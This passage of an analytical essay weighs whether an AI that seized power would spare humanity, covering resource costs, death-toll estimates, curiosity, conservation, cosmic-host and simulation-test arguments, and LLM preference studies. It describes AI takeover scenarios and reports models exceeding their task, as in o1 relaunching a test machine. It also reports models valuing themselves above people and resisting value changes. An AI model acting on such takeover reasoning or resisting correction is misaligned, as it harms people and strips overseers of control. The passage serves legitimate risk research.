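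Soares makes the same point about life on Earth. An indifferent AI can use both the Sun and the biosphere, so it need not choose between them. He recalls from an old calculation that burning the living matter on a square meter of ground yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a day. If so, all the life on land holds about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a ten-thousandth of a second. That energy might slightly speed up an AI that had not yet enclosed the Sun, but it would be negligible afterward.

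Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought Arnault was a bad example. He has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Others said humans would be asking to keep what they already had, which people grant more readily than a gift. One reader replied with an imaginary speech in which a distant successor of today's AI systems refuses to save Earth because every earlier generation of AI would have an equal claim.

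These objections give reasons why an AI might want to spare humans, and Yudkowsky never denied that an AI could do so if it wanted to. He says that if engineers could make an AI care about people, the size of the Solar System would not matter, since people need so little. He is right on this narrow point, because how little people need matters only if the AI has some motive to spare them.

An AI that didn't care about humans might also spare Earth if it wanted very little, such as only a few gigawatts of power. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for such an AI, because one that worked harder would earn them more. He also cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a computer that had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system, started a new copy of that computer, and had it print the answer.

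That shows persistence at an assigned task, not a desire for unlimited resources. His commercial argument is better, and it resembles Hart's about settlers. If companies build many AI systems, most of them could be content with a little power, but one that wanted more would still take Earth's sunlight unless the others stopped it.

### Whether an AI would care even slightly

Christiano argues that an AI would gain so little from killing humans that even a tiny preference about whether they live would outweigh it, though he accepts that a completely indifferent AI would probably be fatal. The question is then whether an AI would have such a preference. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and most societies would willingly spend more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. An AI's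 preferences are also likely to be messy, and humans would feature prominently in them because they built it. Christiano could imagine putting the chance that an AI cares a little as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans a tiny bit would be almost as hard as making it share human values in full. To give an AI even one billionth of the right concern for humans, engineers would have to define that concern and make sure it survived as the AI became more intelligent. Making it stronger would then be the easy part. So if they fail at full concern, it will probably be because the AI cares about the wrong thing, in which case a small amount of that concern would not help.

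Christiano replies that slight concern might arise without anyone engineering it. No one designed humans to be kind to other species, yet he thinks they would devote well over a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. Kindness this slight uses so few resources that natural selection hardly acts against it. Companies train AI systems to imitate people and reward them for treating people well, which seems at least as likely as evolution to produce some kindness. He therefore found it strange to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind than humans.

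Soares doubted that humans have the trait Christiano described. He suspected that humans who met a young alien species would sooner teach it the meaning of friendship than simply grant its wishes. By the end of the exchange, he was more inclined to think that an AI might keep people and warp them in a direction it preferred, though he would commit only to a probability of at least one in 1,000.

Human kindness is weak evidence about minds in general, because humans are only one species and evolved in small groups whose members depended on one another. But near certainty that no AI will be kind requires a strong argument. Soares's argument about engineering is not enough, because humans became kind without anyone engineering them to be. His argument does give a reason to expect that any concern an AI has will differ from human concern.

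### Concern for the wrong thing

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", and describes many ways this could still go badly. The AI might grant any wish, including one for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the moral standards of the 2020s forever. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

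An AI's preferences would also affect one another. Even people who love nature might remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to improve humans. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore reject the idea that an AI with partly human values would leave humans a proportionate part of the future, and they think even a small enclosure of happy people is unlikely.

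Christiano thought this made kindness sound more difficult than it is. Most people trying to help another species would try something else if they found that it hated their proposal. They would not need a complete theory of its interests to know that it did not want to die. He was talking about species that can say what they want, as humans can.

A human reserve also requires less than a good future does. In several of the supplement's disasters, an AI does too much for people or to them, and an AI that left humans a planet and otherwise kept out would avoid those. But keeping out can also be dangerous. In one example, an AI uploads everyone into a computer and leaves them alone, and the first people to master their new surroundings become dictators for as long as the stars last. An AI with odd preferences would also need a reason to choose restraint over everything else it could do with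 Earth. A wish to conserve might be one, though it has problems too.

### When slight concern is enough

Suppose a digital civilization will eventually reach a billion galaxies, each with 100 billion stars, and keeping Earth livable delays its growth by one month. If it loses one part in 60 billion of those stars for each month of delay, as before, the total loss is about 1.7 billion stars.

Slight concern is a preference for human survival strong enough to justify giving up only a tiny share of resources. Suppose the civilization would give up one part in 10 billion, however much it owned. That is enough for the reserve here, and would still be enough if the delay were nearly six months.

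But a preference can also be weak because it has a fixed limit. The civilization might value human survival as much as a million stars, for example. It would sincerely prefer humans to live, and would save them if the delay were less than about 26 minutes, but it would let them die to avoid a delay of a month.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that he had always meant a willingness to give up a small share of resources, and that humans often have it. Even people who try to maximize the general good would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter thought it absurd to expect this reluctance in a superintelligence, since it looks like a human failure to take large numbers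 seriously.

Greenblatt's reply seems right about humans, who usually treat killing someone as different from failing to create something of equal value. An AI with slight concern for humans might or might not have a similar rule against killing. If it did, it would not compare humanity with stars at all. If it instead cared only about how the universe ended up, it would have no reason to favor people just because they were there first.

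Concern of the right form can still fail if delay becomes expensive. The table applies a willingness to give up one part in 10 billion to the same one-month delay:

| Circumstances | Cost of one month's delay | Is slight concern enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The civilization is patient and has no rivals | One part in 60 billion | Yes |
| It values everything 1% less for each month it waits | 1% | No |
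| An equal rival doubles every month and does not wait | A third of its eventual share | No |
| The rival agrees to wait too | One part in 60 billion | Yes |

The third row shows what happens if the two divide everything in proportion to their size. A civilization that waits a month ends up with a third of the total instead of half, because its rival has become twice as large. Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Any one AI may gain a great deal by hurrying, even though all of them together gain almost nothing. An enforceable agreement to wait would therefore help humans more than a large increase in each AI's concern for them.

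Greenblatt lists impatience and races among the ways slight concern could fail. He notes that impatient AI systems would also be more willing to make deals with humans and less interested in a takeover whose benefits came slowly. A third way it could fail is that an AI would never get around to saving anyone. Large human organizations are bad at acting on very small priorities because somebody has to notice them and arrange the work, even when it would take very few resources. An AI reorganizing a planet's industry might be better at this, and he considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

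An AI might also care about a vast number of other things as much as it cares about people, as a reader of Greenblatt's notes suggests. If ten billion of them each needed one part in 60 billion of its resources, providing for them all would use a sixth of everything it had. It would then have to choose among them, and it might not choose humans.

### Two estimates of the death toll

Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% if AI systems with aims their developers never intended seize effectively all power. He expects about half of all people to die in that case. He counts it as death if an AI changes someone into a very different person without informed consent, so his figure covers part of what Soares feared. His reasoning about industrial growth runs as follows:

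1. There is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive.
2. There is about a 20% chance that such a motive is not enough, for reasons like those above. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives a 68% chance that it exists and is enough.
3. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is much larger, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. This lowers the chance of failure in step 2 from 20% to about 15%, and raises the result to 72%.
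4. The AI might not want rapid growth at all, which raises it a little further, to about 75%.

That leaves a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Greenblatt adds about 4% for an AI that actively wants people dead or drastically altered, and 5% for extinction during the takeover, when killing people might help the AI win. Together with the 15%, these come to about 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

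The estimate depends mostly on the first step. Another reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI would have even a small motive at only 10–15%. At 15%, the result after step 2 is 12% instead of 68%, and most people probably die. Greenblatt's 85% includes both an AI's own concern for humans and outside incentives, such as trade with other civilizations that want humans alive. Anyone who doubted those incentives would have to lower it.

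These numbers are all subjective estimates, and Greenblatt calls the subject very speculative. In the comments on Soares's essay, he had earlier given a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people. He lowered this to about a third after thinking a little longer, and later to about 20%. Both changes came from reconsidering the arguments, since there is no data on AI takeovers.

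John Clark Levin (2026), in a reply to Greenblatt, expects superintelligence to kill either few people or nearly everyone. Counting outcomes with no takeover, he estimates a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or near-extinction. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die.

One of Levin's reasons is that an AI would kill billions through careless growth and spare the rest only if its concern for humans fell within a narrow range. It would have to care enough to disarm humans without exterminating them, but not enough to mind the billions of deaths. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would also fight, so the AI would have to defeat them, and it might decide to remove the threat for good. This is a serious difficulty for Greenblatt's middle cases, in which some people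 live on in shelters, but less of one if the AI has already disarmed everyone before the damage begins.

Levin also expects human defenses to fail suddenly. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until something overwhelms them, and then deaths rise quickly. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison illustrates his view but is poor evidence for it, since the forces in a crash have little to do with an AI's intentions.

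His last reason is that an AI may not weigh tradeoffs at all. He argues that when current systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a deluded or malicious persona, and that a superintelligence might do something similar, even at great risk to itself. In that case, it would hardly matter that sparing Earth would take few resources.

Levin's 29% includes futures in which an AI keeps a tiny fraction of humanity alive in zoo-like conditions, where people have no power over their own lives. This would be a human reserve only if those people had their own territory and resources.

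## Whether curiosity or a wish to conserve would protect humans

An AI that cared nothing for human welfare might still want to watch what humans do. Kuiper and Morris thought an old civilization would spare a young one to learn from it, and Fogg thought living planets were worth more as sources of knowledge than as land. Elon Musk has proposed building an AI with a similar motive.

### A curious AI

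The stated mission of Musk's company xAI, founded in 2023, is to understand the universe. Musk said that year that a maximally curious AI would favor humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not", in remarks quoted in Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He preferred making an AI curious to programming it with morality, because someone would then have to decide whose morality to use.

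Musk gave the argument in more detail to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He expects human intelligence to become less than 1% of the total, and doubts that humans could control minds far more intelligent than their own. Human survival would then depend on what those minds value. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. If it eliminated humanity, it would gain a few more robots or solar cells like the ones it already had, and would lose everything it might have learned. Musk added that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. He called all this a matter of probability, not certainty.

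The estimates of the resources a reserve would need support Musk's claim that an AI would gain little by eliminating humans. But he compares humans with very dull alternatives. Patel replied that humans may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, adds that an AI bored by identical robots could build different ones.

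This objection is weaker for a civilization that has spread to other stars. Such a civilization could build more interesting creatures there and still keep the humans, whose original history it could not restart elsewhere. Such creatures would compete with humans mainly at the beginning, when Earth is most of what the AI has.

Mowshowitz also objects, on grounds that don't depend on resources, that an AI that wants to know where humanity is going gets the simplest answer if humanity goes nowhere. Alexander makes a similar point about an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the Solar System, which would be easiest if the Solar System were empty. Curiosity protects complicated things only if the AI enjoys studying them more than having finished.

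### Complexity as a scarce resource

A more ambitious argument tries to do without any special taste for humans. It holds that almost any AI, whatever it wants, would find humanity worth preserving:

1. An AI learns by finding patterns that let it describe the world more briefly, which computer scientists call compression.
2. A better description of the world helps an AI pursue any goal.
3. A simulation only unfolds patterns that the AI already has, so to learn more it must observe complicated things that it did not make.
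4. Human civilization is the most complicated thing known in a universe that consists mostly of empty space, gas and rock.
5. Interference would contaminate the data, so the AI should leave humans alone and perhaps hide from them.

The conclusion is a version of the zoo hypothesis in which a digital civilization keeps humans in a reserve and conceals itself from them. This would apply even to an AI that wanted only to make paper clips, because it might one day meet a rival from another star and could not know in advance which knowledge would help it win.

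The third step is too strong. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and became far better than any human by playing against itself. Simulation can teach an AI a great deal about what follows from rules it already knows. But nobody has a complete set of rules for a human society, so an AI would have to watch real people at least until its simulations predicted them well. This gives it a reason to study humans for a while.

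The fourth step would stop being true once a digital civilization existed. Billions of artificial minds with different designs and histories would probably be more complicated than humanity. They would also be better evidence about the rival from another star, if that rival was a machine too. Humans would no longer be the richest thing to study, though they would still be the only record of how the digital civilization began.

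Yudkowsky and Soares respond similarly to the idea that an AI would value human opinions for their variety. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence could get more varied advice, using less energy, by designing many kinds of AI minds. They note that a human and a chess program together play better than the human alone but worse than the program alone.

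### Whether copies or a single generation would be enough

Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone and then destroy the originals because they were inconvenient to keep. It would use the scans to run simulations, most of them crude, until it had learned the general principles of intelligent life. Then it would lose interest and take Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. He is half joking, but the possibility of replacing people with scans is a serious problem for the argument that curiosity would protect humans, because an AI that wants information about people needs the people only if it can't get the information more easily another way.

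An AI interested in human beings as individuals could learn most of what it wanted from a small fraction of the eight billion now alive. To estimate how common a human trait is to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs a random sample of about 9,600 people. To have a 95% chance of including at least one person with a one-in-a-million trait, the researcher needs about 3 million. But the history of a whole civilization is a single case that an AI could not study by sampling, so curiosity about where humanity is heading would protect more people.

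How long an AI would keep watching depends on how quickly it ran out of things to learn. Some people think a single generation would supply all the data it needed, while others think that humans would be a useful clue to what aliens are like for billions of years. A simple model shows why they can disagree so widely. Suppose that watching the first generation is worth a million times what it costs the AI to keep people for that long, and that each later generation teaches it a fixed fraction of what the one before did:

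| What each generation teaches, compared with the last | Generations worth keeping | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as much | 7 | 175 |
| Half as much | 20 | 500 |
| 99% as much | 1,375 | about 34,000 |

If the value falls even more slowly, so that the hundredth generation teaches a hundredth as much as the first and the thousandth a thousandth as much, the AI would keep people for a million generations, or 25 million years. The rate of decline therefore matters far more than how interesting humans are at the start. If the first generation were a thousand times more valuable, the figure in the second row of the table would rise only from 20 generations to 30.

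An AI could also get rid of humans now and bring them back later. Vladimir Nesov accepts, in a comment on his essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, that a stingy superintelligence could restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. AI systems pretending to be humans would raise the first generation. Everyone now alive would die, though humanity would have a future.

Reconstructing a human society later would suit an AI that was merely curious, because it could avoid the early delay to its growth and still have people to watch. One reply, from the complexity argument, is that a society raised by actors would no longer be the undisturbed original. But this would protect humans only if the AI cared more about the difference between the original and a good reconstruction than about avoiding the delay.

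### The conservation analogy

Perhaps an AI would want to preserve humans for their own sake, as some people want to preserve wild species they will never see. Musk has used chimpanzees as an example of such preservation, but also as a warning. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him saying that humans pushed other primates "into a very small habitat" after becoming much smarter than them. Both uses are accurate, since chimpanzees still exist but have lost most of their land.

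In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, after cars replaced most working horses. People kept the rest because a few were still useful and because some people love horses. An 80% decline in the human population would kill about 6.4 billion people. A conservationist who cared only about preserving species would not object, since the remaining 1.6 billion would be in no danger of dying out, and even a few thousand might be enough to keep the species alive.

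Yudkowsky and Soares make their main argument against the analogy in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*. They doubt that an AI would acquire a humanlike wish to preserve nature, because they expect its desires to be strange. Even if it did, they think humans would fare badly, because people's wish to conserve nature is mixed with everything else they value. People campaign for pandas but let the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog disappear, and many would happily eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

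Even nature lovers might want to remove some parasites, such as screwworm flies, whose larvae eat their way out of living animals. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that, with good enough technology, people might instead make the flies inject an anesthetic or lay their eggs in plants. An AI might find some human states of mind just as objectionable and breed people who could not feel loneliness or who had no music.

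Humans have gone further than this with screwworms. In the twentieth century, the United States eliminated them from its territory by releasing sterilized males to protect cattle, which supports the claim that the wish to preserve nature usually gives way to other interests. But FUNAI leaves isolated peoples as they are, including customs its staff might dislike, and most conservationists would object to redesigning a wild species. So some human conservation respects wildness, and an AI could inherit that respect.

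Unlike flies, people can also object to being changed. A keeper that left them unchanged because they objected would be acting on concern for what humans want. A keeper that wanted only to conserve the species might treat the objection as one more feature of the species.

One of Nesov's readers gives an example of how little preservation can involve. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, paid to recover Apollo 11 rocket engines from the ocean floor, though they had no practical use, and gave them to the Smithsonian Institution, where they became museum pieces. The reader suggests that an AI's equivalent might be storing a scan of your brain.

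### What training on human writing might pass on

Nesov's comparison with intelligent octopuses assumes that AI systems would pick up some concern for others from human writing, and does not rely on curiosity. He says that humans, despite their own concern for others, drive species toward extinction when preserving them takes a lot of resources or is hard to coordinate. Farm animals suffer because people get something useful out of them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no reason to mistreat them, and it could easily treat them well if it cared even slightly.

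If this is right, curiosity could make things worse. An AI that values people as data has a use for them again, and laboratory animals are in much the same position as farm animals. Humans would be safer with an AI that had no use for them but some goodwill than with one that was only fascinated by them.

A reader objects that humans have a bad record with indigenous peoples and with species they did not care about enough, so AI systems trained on human data should be no better. Another replies that people put some effort into conserving endangered species and historic objects, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be plenty to keep humans alive. The second reader is right that this fraction would be enough, but an AI could inherit the average human's willingness to conserve and direct it at something other than humans.

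Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model trained on human writing can imitate human values without inheriting them. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they compare training to evolution, which gave humans appetites that led them to eat healthy food on the savannah but now lead them to eat Oreos. An AI whose behavior looks kind in training might likewise stop acting kindly once it has more options. They also cite xAI's model Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could support. They conclude that nobody can give an AI exactly the desires they intend, whether for truth or anything else.

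This is good evidence that training produces surprises, but weaker evidence that it leaves no concern for humans at all. Nesov's argument requires only a small amount of concern, even if nobody aimed precisely at it. Unlike most questions about a digital civilization, researchers can study whether training leaves such concern by testing models that companies have already trained.

### Models playing alien civilizations

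*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment very close to the zoo hypothesis, in which the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played civilizations that discover one another. Each civilization had a pacifist, militarist or isolationist outlook. In every round it decided how to develop its military, technology, production, consumption and stores, and how to deal with its neighbors. A war of annihilation could succeed if the attacker had at least twice its target's military strength, and the winner then gained half of the target's supply of most resources.

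Militarists almost always attacked weaker civilizations, but Xue and colleagues had programmed them to do so with instructions that contained the dark forest argument. The attacks show that the models could follow this reasoning, but they provide very little evidence about what the models would do without it.

The isolationists behaved less predictably. They were instructed to stay hidden, yet they watched their neighbors for a while and then offered friendship to the weak or peaceful ones. The rules may have produced this apparently spontaneous preference for contact over concealment. Any civilization that had discovered another had to express friendliness, start cooperating, refuse to cooperate or launch a war, so none could watch in silence as a zookeeper does.

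The results also depended on the language model. When messages took time to arrive, the militarists' public actions changed in 62% of cases with GPT-4 and 37% with GPT-3.5.

### What models say they prefer

Other researchers leave out the role-playing and ask models to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer A or B. They asked repeatedly, swapping the order, and then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) to fit the formula

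P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ converts the difference in average utility into a probability. If two outcomes have equal average utility, the model picks each of them half the time. If the difference equals the square root in the formula, it picks the outcome with the higher average utility 84% of the time.

The larger models' choices fitted such a ranking well. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with the model preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues could therefore calculate exchange rates by asking about different numbers of lives. GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans.

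They found that the utility of N units of something usually follows the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

The shape of this curve could matter more to a human reserve than the exchange rates. If an AI valued human lives this way at every scale, going from one person to ten would be worth as much to it as going from a billion to ten billion. By killing 99% of eight billion people, it would lose only about a fifth of the value it places on having all of them rather than one. Such an AI would make a great effort to save the last few thousand people and very little effort to save the rest. The questions did not use large enough numbers to show that models value billions of people this way.

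Larger models were also more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring because taking Earth would require coercion. They were less willing to have their values changed, which would help preserve any concern for humans they already had but would make it harder to instill that concern if they lacked it.

The forced choice between A and B may have created some of these preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o and found that the model ranked them when it had to favor one side, but consistently valued all lives equally when it could give a neutral answer. The retest compared nationalities, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o would still put itself above people if it had a neutral option. But *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the problem is widespread. When 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends",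 they did so in 48% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences. A mind that picks a side only when forced to may not care enough about either side to give anything up for it.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examined this more directly by fitting preference rankings for seven newer models in four areas, including animals. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them. Yet outcomes that a model ranked highly failed to work as incentives. Stated concern for humans is therefore poor evidence that a model would accept a month's delay for their sake.

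### How models treat the weaker party

Humans would be the weaker party in a digital civilization, so how models treat animals may be more relevant than how they rank nationalities. In one of several tests in *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) showed 17 models 1,003 remarks that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognized 86% of the remarks as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong. Newer models were not consistently more critical.

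The models largely followed Western custom. When four of them were asked to continue sentences about killing or eating animals, they complied 59% of the time for pigs, cows and chickens but refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. So training passes on concern for other species, but also the human habit of withholding it from animals people find useful.

Another test separated species from cognitive capacity. Seven models had to say whether a dying human or a dying chimpanzee should get the only dose of a medicine, with each patient's capacity set to high or low. In earlier research, people favored the human in every case. The models were neutral when the two patients had equal capacity. When the chimpanzee had more, five models favored it and the other two stayed neutral.

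By the same standard, a digital civilization more capable than humans would rank its own members first, which could be bad for humans living among them. But the test allowed only one survivor, whereas a reserve would take a tiny share of a civilization's resources and require no sacrifice of its members. A person can value humans far above dogs and still feed a dog. Jotautaitė and colleagues also caution that mentioning cognitive capacity may have led the models to treat it as important, and that the questionnaires were probably in the models' training data.

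### When sparing an animal has a price

*HarvestBench* (2026) is the experiment most like the choice a digital civilization would face, because sparing an animal means accepting a loss. A model controls an agent doing farm work and, when an animal is in its way, has to decide whether to take the loss or drive over it. Some briefings include an instruction to act morally, and others do not mention morality.

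All six reasoning models killed significantly fewer animals when the briefing told them to act morally. The instruction had less effect when the models could not reason before acting. Without it, one model considered whether it was supposed to avoid the animals, noticed that the briefing listed no penalty, and decided "there's no downside to driving over the pig". The transcripts show no sign that the models that spared animals had guessed that the test was about the animals.

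This is more encouraging for Nesov than for Musk. The models had evidently learned that running over a pig is bad, and they gave something up to avoid it once something made morality relevant. But they did not apply this knowledge unprompted, and nobody outside a digital civilization could write its instructions. Even under the moral briefing, the models killed wild animals more often than farm animals. One possible reason is that they treated the farm animals as someone's property, and people in a reserve would have no owner to object if they were harmed.

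Companies will probably train the minds of a digital civilization very differently from these models, and those minds may then change themselves. The experiments do weaken the claim that training on human data leaves a model with no concern for weaker creatures. They are therefore evidence against the view of the reader of Greenblatt's notes who thought even a small motive to spare humans unlikely. But the experiments give little reason to think that such concern would survive a large increase in power.

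### The condition of the people who remain

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a scenario in which an all-powerful AI keeps some humans much as people keep pandas. It feeds and protects them and gives them enough variety to be worth watching, but it designs the zoo for its own benefit. Tegmark also describes how a kinder-sounding goal could lead to the same result. An AI told by its designers to keep at least a billion people safe and happy confines them and entertains them with virtual reality and drugs.

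Alexander thinks a curious keeper could be much worse. It might find suffering as interesting as happiness and make half of humanity suffer as a control group, or it might keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happens. Fortune (2023) drew a parallel with the 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures for entertainment. These places would be versions of Ball's laboratory rather than human reserves.

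Nesov's permanent disempowerment is far more comfortable. Humans would not control the future, but they may still live extremely well. He estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach and that humans would get a tiny sliver of them. He sees no reason why an AI that had decided to keep humans would do it badly within that share. The AI could make any goods or services they needed, so only matter and energy would limit them. No human could grow into a mind as powerful as the strongest AI systems, because that would take more matter than humans had.

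He also argues that living under a superintelligence need not take away anyone's freedom. People obey the laws of physics in every detail without being coerced, and a superintelligence could similarly set the conditions of life and leave the decisions to those living it. But a superintelligence, unlike physics, would have preferences and could change those conditions whenever it liked, so people would be free only as long as it wanted them to be.

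Nesov does not insist that humans remain biological or have a place of their own, and he thinks they might exist as one part of a computation spread across the universe. If they did stay on Earth, their limited share of resources would eventually constrain them. Growing food for everyone now alive takes about one part in 2,000 of the sunlight that reaches the planet. If the population grew by 1% a year, it would need all of that sunlight in less than 800 years. Before then, people would need to have fewer children or get more resources from the digital civilization, which could refuse.

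## Strategic reasons a digital civilization might have to spare humans

A digital civilization that cared nothing for humans might still spare them to protect its own interests. In the models of unseen third parties, restraint is worthwhile when qL > g, where q is the chance that taking from humans brings punishment, L is the loss from that punishment, and g is the gain from taking. A month's delay might deprive a patient digital civilization of only one part in 60 billion of its eventual resources, so g is tiny. Even a remote chance of punishment could therefore be enough, though it is harder to say who would do the punishing.

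### Older civilizations as judges

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that newcomers should expect to have superiors. By "cosmic host" he means whatever being or group of beings has the most say over the cosmos as a whole. It might consist of civilizations the size of galaxies, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation, or gods. Applied to a digital civilization, his argument runs roughly as follows:

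1. A cosmic host probably exists, because there are several independent ways for one to arise. For example, if space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations, even if none is close enough for astronomers to see.
2. The host may care about what happens in places it does not control.
3. It can influence those places indirectly. It might meet the newcomer later, or it might predict what the newcomer will do and adjust its own behavior elsewhere in ways the newcomer cares about.
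4. Its members may have common norms, as countries have the Geneva Conventions.
5. A newcomer that breaks these norms may suffer for it, so it has a selfish reason to follow them, besides any moral reason.

None of this implies that the norms protect humans. Bostrom advises humans to build an AI that becomes a "good cosmic citizen", and he thinks that caring only about the human species might be objectionable. Concluding that humans would be safe requires the further premise that the host disapproves of those who destroy their makers.

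Alexey Turchin, who has written his own message to future AI systems, expects alien AI systems to judge Earth's AI by how it behaved in earlier dealings, according to proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021). Miller, Häggström and colleagues add in their open letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023), that aliens may have received Earth's radio signals, so they might be able to tell whether the humans they met were survivors or replacements that an AI had made later.

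A commenter who answered the letter in the role of an indifferent AI asked why other AI systems would trust it any less for killing humans. The doubt is reasonable, because sparing humans would take so little that a treacherous AI might do it just to look trustworthy. But killing them could still be damaging evidence. Suppose that half of all newcomers are trustworthy, and that all the trustworthy ones and 90% of the treacherous ones spare their makers. An observer who finds the makers alive should raise the probability that the newcomer is trustworthy from 50% to only 53%, but one who finds that the newcomer killed them should lower it to zero. A newcomer that wanted trading partners would then have good reason to spare its makers, though it would get little credit for doing so. This example assumes that trustworthy newcomers always spare their makers. If aliens themselves began as machines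 that replaced their makers, they may see nothing wrong with a newcomer doing the same.

If the zoo hypothesis is true, aliens who might judge an AI's conduct are already watching Earth. Miller and colleagues point out that these aliens have left life on Earth alone, so they presumably don't object to it, but they might object to an AI that turned the planet into paper clips. However, aliens who believe in non-contact might regard the AI as part of Earth's natural development and let it kill humans, much as they let smallpox kill them. They would have more reason to intervene when the AI tried to leave the Solar System, but that might be too late for the people on Earth.

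A host that judges newcomers could still want humans gone, a possibility Bostrom raises in an appendix. AI systems that escape their civilizations' control might nearly always end up with the same goal. If the host consists mostly of such systems, it may prefer that humans lose control too, since that would add another member that shares its goal. But if these systems end up with competing goals that each demand a lot of resources, the host may hope that humans keep control. Bostrom thinks human values are comparatively easy to satisfy, because people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

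Bostrom allows that members of the cosmic host may be in open conflict, though he notes that enemies sometimes both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop the fighting. *What can we say about the cosmic host* questions whether the idea is testable and argues that its assumptions about the motives of aliens and AI systems need better support. Humans don't know the host's norms, and Bostrom replies that a superintelligence would be better at working them out. That may be so, but it gives humans no reason to expect the norms to favor them.

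### A mind that might be in a test

The watchers could be much closer than another galaxy if the world is a simulation. In *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom calculated what fraction of all people with experiences like ours would be simulated. In simplified form, it is

FN / (FN + 1)

F is the fraction of civilizations that develop the ability to simulate their ancestors and choose to use it, and N is the average number of whole histories each of these civilizations simulates. If one civilization in a million does this, but each runs a billion histories, FN is 1,000 and 99.9% of such people are simulated. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilization gains the ability, almost none that has it uses it, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

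Miller and colleagues argue that this gives an AI a reason for restraint. If humans survive the invention of superintelligence, they will consider the period one of the most important in history. They might simulate it many times to find out how likely they were to fail, or for fun, as people now play strategy games about the Second World War. An AI that seems about to take over the world should therefore suspect that it is in one of these simulations. Some of them may be tests, and an AI that destroyed humanity in a test would show that people should not trust it in the real world.

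Nate Soares, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, doubts that such a test could fool a superintelligence. The real world contains vastly more computing power than any simulation humans could run. An AI could give itself problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring very large numbers. If it solved them, it would know that it had more computing power than such a simulation could provide. Soares also sees no reason to think simulators would reward an AI for kindness to humans rather than for skill at pursuing its own goals.

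David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, accepts that people today could not build a convincing test but thinks their distant descendants could. He imagines a future in which humans have kept control of their AI systems and settled a large part of the universe. They would then have the resources to deceive a young AI that had only just become able to take over a planet. He proposes that they simulate many societies on the verge of building such an AI, watch what each one does, and reward those that behave as follows:

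1. The AI prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival, but otherwise leaves people alone.
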